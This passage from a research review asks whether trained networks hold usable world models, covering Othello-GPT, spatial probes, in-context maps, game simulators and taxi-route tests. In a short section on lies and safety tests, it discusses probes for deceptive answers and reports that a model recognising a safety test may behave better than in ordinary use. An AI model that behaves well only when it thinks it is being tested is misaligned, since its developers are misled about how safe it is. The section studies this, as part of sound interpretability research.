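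*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second copy of the board. It removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square at the sixth layer, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper presents as evidence that the network has no other copy. But 33% is strangely low, because a probe that always answered "empty" would have been right about 47% of the time on Li and colleagues' positions. The new probe may not have trained properly. The test also covers only linear copies at one layer.

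The network may also be able to find legal moves without using its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where their probes could read all 64 squares with the first layer where the network's output stage, applied early, gave the right moves. From about move 30, the right moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, most squares are full and the empty ones are more likely to be legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut. But editing the internal board after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board at this stage, perhaps to refine an early guess.

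The probes also may not show that the network has learned the shape of the board. Li and colleagues took the probe weights for each square, reduced them to points in three dimensions, and joined the points for neighbouring squares. For trained networks, this produced a shape somewhat like the board's grid, but an untrained network also produced a jumbled grid. Neighbouring squares tend to fill up together in Othello, so even random projections of the moves preserve some of these relationships, and the probes detect them.

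The edits show that the trained network uses its record of individual squares. That result doesn't depend on this picture, and it doesn't confirm it either, because nobody edited the arrangement of the squares. Sixty-four separate probes would work equally well if the network stored 64 unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) makes the related point that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and that separate probes ignore what combinations of square and colour share.

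### Larger models

To get evidence that didn't depend on probes, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello for *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the models worse.

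Yuan and Søgaard then ran two models on the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models and the method. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

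High similarity between two models doesn't seem to show that they share a board, because both could record only the list of moves. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and models with that much training still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games. Similarity between models that haven't yet learned the rules is weak evidence of a shared board. As further evidence, Yuan and Søgaard point out that the models give similar activations to neighbouring squares, but Li and colleagues' untrained network is a reason for caution about that too. Yuan and Søgaard's study does show that larger models of several designs can learn to make legal moves, but without edits it can't show that those models use a board to do so.

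### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, did use edits, and asked what happens when a network has to learn two games at once. They kept the eight-layer design and trained networks on 40 million games, half from ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and half from one of these variants:

| Variant | How it differs from Classic |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour |
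| DelFlank | A new disc must touch one of the player's own, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but a different token stands for each square |

They also trained a network on NoMidFlip and DelFlank together. They scored each network on a scale from 0 (equal probability for every move) to 1 (exactly the right probability for every move). All the networks scored at least 0.98.

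For each mixed network, the researchers trained one set of mine-and-yours probes on Classic games and another on games of the variant. They then edited the network's internal board in one game using directions from the other game's probes. For both NoMidFlip and DelFlank, these edits steered the network's moves nearly as well as edits using the same game's probes.

This is less surprising for some pairs of games than for others. For Classic and NoMidFlip, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, so the mismatched edit was almost the same as the matched one. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67, so a push along one direction also moves the activations about two-thirds as far along the other, and a strong enough push could make up the difference. Chawla and colleagues used a fixed strength at all eight layers and acknowledge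 that this may be more than necessary. The result shows that the board representations for the two games have much in common, but they need not be identical.

With Iago, the directions were unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible, the similarity rose to 0.98. Random directions fitted in the same way reached 0.68, so much of a high score can come from the fitting alone. Yuan and Søgaard's similarities would be easier to judge with a baseline like this. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a single rotation to the activations themselves and applied it while the network was reading a Classic game. At every layer except the last, this made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

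The same opening moves are often legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so a network that uses the same internal board for both games needs some way to tell the games apart. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between games to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond most strongly to squares where the two boards are likely to differ. They steered this group in games where both sets of rules were still possible, and measured how the network divided its probability among moves that were legal in only one of the games. Moves legal only in Classic received 0.48 of this probability without steering, 0.68 with steering towards Classic, and 0.01 with steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering a similar component outside the group had no effect.

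The network doesn't always keep both boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network one of these rare sequences, their probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy at the fifth layer but the DelFlank board with only 67%. A second board would rarely have helped the network during training, because sequences of that length that are legal in both games nearly always come from Classic.

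### From Othello to text

The original network's predicted moves depend on internal states that record each square as mine, yours or empty. Editing these states changes the predicted moves to match the edited board, even when no game could reach that board. This meets the standard for causal use. MetaOthello extends the result to networks with more than one set of rules, though they all have the same small design and learned from simulated games. Nobody has shown that such a network could use its board for anything beyond the kind of game it was trained on, and Mitchell doubts that its rules would adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

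Othello is an unusually favourable case because the board and whose turn it is determine exactly which moves are legal, so a network that predicts legal moves gains from tracking every square. Random games also offer few other regularities. Even switching the training data to championship games left the best probe wrong on about six squares of an average board, although there were also far fewer of those games. A model trained on text can often predict the next word from common phrases or the general topic without tracking the situation the text describes.

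The same experiments are also much harder to run on text. A short program can compute the correct board after any list of Othello moves, but there is no agreed list of everything a paragraph implies about the world. Even in Othello, where every square is known, researchers first chose labels that hid the network's linear representation of the board. The effects of an edit are also harder to check in text. After an edit to the network's internal board, anyone can calculate which moves should now be legal, but many different sentences could reasonably follow if a researcher changed a fact inside a language model.

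Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that people often confuse whether a model has learned the structure of language with whether this gives it a model of the world that language describes. The two questions need different evidence. They are more closely linked in Othello, because each token names a square and each list of tokens determines the board position.

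Mitchell concluded in 2025 that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still missing. Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), but they also think that these models combine sophisticated internal states with simple heuristics, and that researchers have to ask which is responsible for a given task. Othello-GPT is a reason to look for such states in language models, but researchers still have to find and edit them in each case.

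## Do other trained models use what probes find in them?

Studies of models other than Othello-GPT have mostly focused on narrow questions about the world with known answers, such as where a city is, which of two objects is on top, or how many shapes a picture contains.

### Places and directions

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 language models the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes could predict roughly where a place is and when a person lived. But a model can learn such facts just from which names tend to occur together. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that recovered geography from these patterns alone, including the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

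Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked place or time, and they changed the activity of some. Showing that a model uses a map would take a more specific test. For example, a researcher could change the activations for Lisbon until the probe places it in Norway, then check whether the model gives it colder winters and different neighbours.

Tehenan and colleagues tried something similar with a much simpler space. They gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which isn't surprising, because a probe can succeed by recognising the relation word, such as "above".

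If the model has spatial axes, its activations for "above and right" should resemble the sum of those for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.40 in the full activations, but 0.99 when they kept just the few directions along which the relations differed most. The additive structure is therefore confined to a small part of the activations, which may or may not affect the model's output.

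To find out, they asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions to its activations just before it answered. They counted the answer as a success if it named the direction they had added.

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse than "in front of". If the model used one axis for both, steering backwards along it should have worked about as well as steering forwards.

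The perfect scores are ambiguous too, for the same reason as the edits to BERT's last layer. A push that makes the model answer "above" could mean "the cup is above the table" or just "say 'above'". Asking which object is lower would be a better test, because only the first meaning should change the answer to "the table". Othello-GPT passed a test of this kind, because the same push led to different legal moves in different positions.

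### A layout learned from the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, used layouts that a model can't know from its training, a method from a 2025 study by Park and colleagues. The researchers assign common, unrelated words at random to the squares of a grid. They then simulate a walk between neighbouring squares and list the words in the order visited. The grid is never described to the model, but as the list gets longer, the model's activations for words in neighbouring squares become more alike.

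Lepori and colleagues measured this in two ways. The first, normalised Dirichlet energy, compares neighbours with all pairs of words:

energy = sum of squared distances between neighbours ÷ sum of squared distances between all pairs

Suppose four words, A, B, C and D, lie on a line in that order, and each has a single activation. If the activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and those between all six pairs add up to 20, so the energy is 3/20 = 0.15. If the activations are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the neighbours' total is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 and the energy is 14/20 = 0.7. The second measure is the correlation between the distance between two words' activations and the number of steps between the words in the layout. It is 1 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

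They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and one OLMo 2 model on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The energy generally fell and the correlation generally rose as the models read more, though sometimes the pattern formed and later faded.

The models then had to continue the list, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. They reliably chose a neighbour when the list was at the start of their own reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separate the list from the answer, and a longer list didn't help. Yet their activations reflected the layout at least as well in this second case.

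Success in the first case may not have depended on the layout. If the last word also appeared earlier in the walk, the word that followed it there must be one of its neighbours, so a model can find that earlier occurrence and copy the next word. The extra tokens may have disrupted this copying.

The second task was harder to solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words related by a rule, such as moving two squares down, and then a new word to apply the rule to. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time for both a one-step and a two-step rule.

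For the one-step rule, this is only slightly better than guessing. The answer always appears next to the given word somewhere in the walk, and a model that picks one of those neighbours at random is right 33% of the time on this grid. On the lines, where most words have only two neighbours, it is right 52% or 53% of the time.

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could follow the rule when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so the models could work out the rule from the pairs when they were given the layout. The activations for the words in the pairs also reflected the layout less well than those for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are "largely inert".

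However, the researchers didn't edit any activations. The models' poor performance shows that they couldn't use the layout well enough to solve the task, but the layout may still have influenced some answers. The comparison with written coordinates is also fair only if the activations record the layout accurately. Energy can fall while several words remain out of place, and a model that relied completely on an inaccurate layout would still make many mistakes. To tell whether the layout has no effect or is just too inaccurate, researchers would have to change it in the activations and see whether the answers change.

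They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did reasonably well on the lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. The researchers couldn't see the activations of these models, so they couldn't tell whether the models lacked a usable map or had one and failed to use it.

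### Solved problems as a prompt

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026) that models do better if the prompt first shows them solved versions of the task. Each solved problem contains a walk, some pairs that follow the two-step rule, and one more word with its answer. Each walk assigns words to squares differently, so the model can't copy positions from one problem to the next.

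The tests used three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and five layouts, including a triangular grid and one whose opposite edges join up. Accuracy rose with the number of solved problems, even when those problems used different layouts from the question. The models might already have had the map, like the rats in latent-learning experiments, which showed what they knew only when they had a reason to.

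Results from probes are consistent with this. Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes to tell which words were neighbours. In the middle of the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.78 with no solved problems in the prompt and 0.76 with 16, so adding solved problems hadn't improved the map. But it had changed which directions encoded the map. In the last layer, a probe trained on prompts without solved problems scored only 0.66 on activations from prompts with 16, while a probe trained on prompts with 16 scored 0.74.

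An AUROC of 0.78 is also well short of perfect. This supports the suspicion that a model could use its map and still get many answers wrong, although these walks were much shorter than most in the earlier study.

### Is the map behind the improvement?

The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the models used the map, because they can also succeed by elimination. On a 4 × 4 grid, six example pairs for the two-step rule use 12 different words, and the question uses a thirteenth. A model that avoids these 13 words and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time without knowing anything about the layout. Lepori and colleagues' models could have done the same, so their 40% on the two-step rule is not far above guessing either.

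Matsutani and colleagues tested for elimination by shuffling the final walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their improvement had little to do with the layout. Shuffling lowered the accuracy of three commercial models much more. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 solved problems when the walk was in order. Like the smaller models, the commercial models were right more than a third of the time when they chose one of the three remaining words, so elimination can't explain all of the improvement.

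To test directly whether the model uses what the probe finds, Matsutani and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the activations for the words in the final walk. They then trained new probes and repeated the erasure, as in amnesic probing, for 20 rounds in total. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions and made the changes equally large.

The next table shows the results for the 4 × 4 grid. The effect of an erasure is the average fall in the log probability of the right answer, so an effect of 0.1 means that the answer's probability falls by roughly a tenth.

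| Model | Map erased, no solved problems | Random directions erased, no solved problems | Map erased, 16 solved problems | Random directions erased, 16 solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues subtract the random cost from the map cost and ask whether the difference grows when the prompt includes solved problems:

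change = (map cost − random cost, with 16) − (map cost − random cost, with none)

For the smallest model, this is (0.106 − 0.052) − (0.117 − 0.221) = 0.158. The change was positive for all 15 combinations of model and layout and statistically significant for 12 of them. They conclude that solved problems make the models rely more on the map.

The result is less clear when the damage from each kind of erasure is considered separately. In the first row of the table, erasing the map did slightly less damage with the solved problems than without them. The change is positive because the damage from erasing random directions fell much more. Adding solved problems reduced the damage from erasing random directions in all 15 combinations, but increased the damage from erasing the map in only eight. Even with 16 solved problems, erasing the map did more damage than erasing random directions in only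 nine combinations.

One explanation is that solved problems make a model's answers generally less sensitive to disturbances. Erasing the map would then also have done less damage than it did without solved problems, unless the model had come to rely more on the map. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that general damage contributes equally to the effects of both kinds of erasure. With no solved problems, erasing random directions usually did more damage than erasing the map, which is hard to explain if random erasures reveal only general damage.

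The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, new probes in the middle of the smallest model still reached an AUROC of about 0.7, well above chance, so the small drops in performance could underestimate how much the model uses the map. A stronger test would swap the activations of two words in the walk, so that each takes the other's place on the grid, and check whether the answers change to match. The experiment provides some evidence that the models use these maps at least a little when the prompt contains solved problems.

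Two other measurements also changed as one would expect if the models used the map more when given solved problems, but neither shows that they did. The activations for the words in the final example pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map to be degraded, fit the layout better. The models also took a larger share of their information from the walk when they answered.

### Counting shapes

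*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports two kinds of mismatch between what a probe can read from a network and what the network uses. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black squares and rectangles, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. This one also has a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer.

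They then swapped activations between two pictures, one with a square and a rectangle and the other with only the square. In the early layers, moving the rectangle's activations into the second picture changed the count from one to two. This is unsurprising, because it amounts to adding a rectangle.

Swapping the square's activations is more informative because both pictures contain the same square in the same place. In the middle layers, this swap also changed the count from one to two or from two to one, depending on the direction of the swap. The square's patch must therefore have carried information about the rest of the picture by then. Yet linear probes could not decode the count from such patches with any accuracy until the final layers, where the swap no longer had any effect.

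| Where | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with shapes, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Patches with shapes, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The second row can be explained by the fact that the network computes its answer from the summary token. Once that token has finished collecting information from the patches, nothing in the patches can affect the answer. Their record of the count then has no effect, like the value with a weight of zero in the network that adds three digits.

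The third row is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that the patches are still sending information to the summary token at this stage. If so, later layers may overwrite what the researchers put there. The token's early count could then still matter in normal runs, when it matches what arrives later. Swapping the summary token and the patches together would help test this explanation.

In the experiment behind the first row, Huang and Chang took the activations for a rectangle from a picture with three shapes and put them into a picture with only the rectangle. The network's answer rose to two but never to three, and it still rose only to two when the source picture had four shapes. The patch seems to carry something like "there are others" rather than a number. The probe for the exact count did poorly because the patch didn't hold one, so the result doesn't show that the network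 uses a count the probe can't find. Linear probes on Othello-GPT did poorly in much the same way when researchers used them to look for black and white.

The probes may also have had too little data. They were trained on about 750 pictures, and the activations at each patch have 768 dimensions, so a probe could memorise the training pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of pictures was enough in the final layers. Huang and Chang studied one network and made swaps between 20 pairs of pictures, so they can't tell how common such mismatches are.

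### Simulated video games

Some networks learn to simulate a video game by predicting the next frame from recent frames and the player's actions, so that another program can practise in the simulation. Researchers in this field call such a network a world model because of what it does, whether or not anyone has found the state of the game inside it.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of these simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, after they had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The game's memory gives the true positions of the ball and paddle. Zhang scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

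In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an R² above 0.99, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so this result is weak evidence of what the network had learned. The ball's horizontal position is a better test, because probes recovered it with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and −1.31 from the pixels. But probes on the part of IRIS that compresses each frame already reached 0.83, so the later layers, which predict what happens next, added almost nothing to what a probe could recover.

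Zhang then shifted the activations of a middle layer of IRIS along the probe's directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this to confirm that the simulator uses these representations.

That conclusion is too strong. A harder push in almost any direction that affects the output will tend to change the predictions more, so a high correlation doesn't show that the direction represents the ball. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, but not whether the ball moved in the predicted frame. If the simulator uses the ball's position, a push to the right should produce a frame with the ball further right and leave the bricks and paddle unchanged. This would be easy to check because the simulator outputs a picture.

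The effects for the ball were also tiny. Zhang measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. At a push of 40, it was 0.002 for the ball, about the same as changing the probability of heads from 50% to 53%. For the paddle it was 0.033, about the same as changing that probability from 50% to 63%. Zhang suggests that the simulator relies more on the paddle, but equal pushes may not move the two objects by equal amounts. A fair comparison would use pushes that move each object the same distance according to its probe.

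### Lies and safety tests

Developers would like to use probes to tell when a model is lying. To change the model's behaviour as well, they need to know which parts of what the probe reads affect the model's answers. In the experiment on deceptive answers described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma's activations twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to that feature.

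Of the 16 features that best matched the probe, only 2 were also among the 16 to which the answer was most sensitive, and the top 200 on each list shared only 22. Both overlaps are still far larger than chance would give. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted its reading by 24%, while removing features that ranked highly on both lists shifted it by 5% but changed many more answers. Someone who checked the edits only with the probe would therefore have chosen the one that changed fewer answers.

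Part of the problem is that a feature can match the probe's direction perfectly but rarely be active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading. Removing 16 of these changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction. So the probe did help find features the model uses, once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was.

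Removing the features that ranked highly on both lists didn't make the model honest. The model answered "False" more often, but its accuracy under the instruction to deceive, about 40%, didn't improve.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its developer may overestimate how safe it is. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, describes internal directions connected with fake or suspicious situations. When researchers pushed the model's activations away from these directions during tests for misbehaviour, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

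This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on such states, but it doesn't show that they represent "this is a test". They might equally represent "something here is odd", which would also make a model more careful with a phishing email. Researchers could try to distinguish these two explanations by weakening the same directions while the model handles real but suspicious requests. If the model becomes careless with those too, the directions probably represent suspicion in general.

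## Can behaviour alone show that a network has a model of the world?

Tolman used only behaviour to test whether rats have a mental map. He predicted what a rat with a map would do once its usual route was gone, then watched what it did. Some researchers test networks in the same way. They define a model of the world by how a system must behave in new situations, so they need only its outputs. They don't have to choose labels for a probe or check an edit, and they can test commercial models whose activations they can't see.

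### Two routes to one corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea exact for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network allows at least one continuation after one sequence but not after the other.

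Here is an invented town with eight intersections, north at the top, and a street between each pair of neighbours:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A taxi can get from 5 to 2 by going north and then east, or east and then north. After either route, it can legally go east twice. If a network accepts that continuation after one route and rejects it after the other, it has made a compression error.

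Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. They can't try every continuation, so they sample 30 that the network produces after one route and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair of routes scores 0 if the network rejects any of the 30, and 1 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

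Intersections 2 and 3 show why distinction needs a separate test. A taxi at either can go west, east or south, so a network could confuse the two and still get every next move right. But going east twice is legal from 2 and not from 3. Among continuations of up to three moves, there are three that are legal from 2 but break down at the last move from 3: east-east, east-south-east and south-east-east. The network gets two scores:

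recall = real differences the network respects ÷ all real differences

precision = real differences the network respects ÷ all differences the network makes

Suppose the network accepts east-east and south-east-east only after a route to intersection 2, but accepts east-south-east after routes to both 2 and 3. It has found two of the three real differences between the intersections, so its recall is 2/3. Suppose it also rejects south-west and south-north only after the route to 3, though both are legal from either intersection. It now treats four sequences as differences, of which two are real, so its precision is 1/2.

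A system can score well on next-move prediction without representing the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. It also gets a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall, because it treats every position alike.

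### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

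| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Low recall doesn't prove that the first two networks lacked a map. A driver who knew every street but always took the shortest route would also have less than a 1% chance of taking most legal detours. The 1% cut-off also affects the random-walk network's scores. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, that network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall, much closer to a perfect map's scores. At 0.0001%, its compression rose to 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11.

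They also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program began with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route followed them. When a route took an impossible turn, the program added a false street, choosing the one that fit as many of the following moves as possible. The finished map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. For comparison, they changed random turns in correct routes at the network's error rate. This gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just isolated wrong turns.

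Finally, they forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of rides that the networks still completed legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
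| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the replacement was always the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network's success at 75% fell to 51%. Vafa and colleagues concluded that all three networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

### Was the map missing?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. They averaged the activations at each intersection, then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest average. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. They also trained a linear probe to predict which intersection a legal move would lead to, and it was correct in 89% of cases at intersections they had not used for training.

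To test whether the network used the position encoded in its activations, they changed that position to a different intersection next to the destination and checked whether the network's next turn would reach the destination from there. It did in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% with random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network took impossible turns because it sometimes tracked the taxi's location incorrectly. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping directions, so activating one partly activates others. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network may then take a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This could also explain the strange streets in the reconstructed map. The program that draws the map assumes the taxi is following a street, so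 if the network continues as though the taxi were somewhere else, the program has to draw a street to that place. Changing single turns in correct routes wouldn't have this effect.

The compression failures had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair they could read the correct intersection from the activations at the end of both routes. The network went wrong later, on the long continuations. When they moved the destination further away and left the two routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although they could still read the correct intersection from the activations at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases.

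A low compression score therefore doesn't show that the network mistook one intersection for two. Similarly, rats that ignored the shortcut in the sunburst maze may still have known where the food was. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout the ride raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on detours from 63% to 72%. Both improvements were partial, so either the edit was too weak or the network has other problems as well.

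For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence agrees with the behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other. The behavioural tests were therefore right about these two networks but misleading about the third. Vafa and colleagues could reply that they define recovering the map by the routes a network accepts, and that the third network still fails by that definition. But the definition can't explain why it fails, and it would be a mistake to read it as a claim about what the network had stored.

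Researchers now use the tests to compare training methods, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the Manhattan rides for a network trained to predict both the next turn and its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found that a small network trained this way on random walks lost its place about a sixth as often as the large one.

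### Othello without a probe

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These scores agree with the earlier results from probes and edits for the network trained on random games, but not for the championship network. A probe with one hidden layer read more than 90% of the board squares correctly from the championship network, yet that network almost never passed the compression test.

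One reason may be that 90% accuracy still leaves several squares wrong on each board. Another is that this network learned to predict what people play. Two games can reach the same position by different moves, and the earlier moves may show how strong the players are or which opening they have studied. Treating the two games differently can therefore help a network predict expert moves, even if it represents the board exactly right.

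When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 10% of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other network. The championship network evidently couldn't find legal moves in positions that experts don't reach. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether its record of the board was wrong in those positions or the network failed to use that record.

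### From orbits to forces

A network might predict sequences well using rules that are useless for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a trained network learns from a few examples of a new task. A learner's tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned Newton's physics from data on planetary motion, it should need few examples to learn another quantity that depends on that physics.

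They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each described by the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then continued its training on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network was given the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

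Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. In five samples, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

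The network didn't need forces to predict orbits. Kepler predicted the planets' paths from ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and the network may have done something similar. In the main simulation, a planet's mass also hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the search still produced a wrong formula, in which the force didn't depend on the second mass.

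The failure may also be specific to the network's design. The network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the input didn't indicate which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers do learn a Newtonian model when researchers build in a few general assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends mainly on the most recent ones. How much of the past is included in the network's input affects which model it learns.

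A system may fail in this way even when it has stored the relevant knowledge, as a small test of language models shows. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that they were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they failed to apply a law they had learned. Lepori and colleagues' models, which scored low on grids of words, may also have failed to apply something they had learned.

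### New labels for old boards

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labelled games. They then checked how it labelled other games, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. A network that relies on a model of the board should give two games the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and should often give them different labels when they don't. They scored each tendency from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect.

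| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

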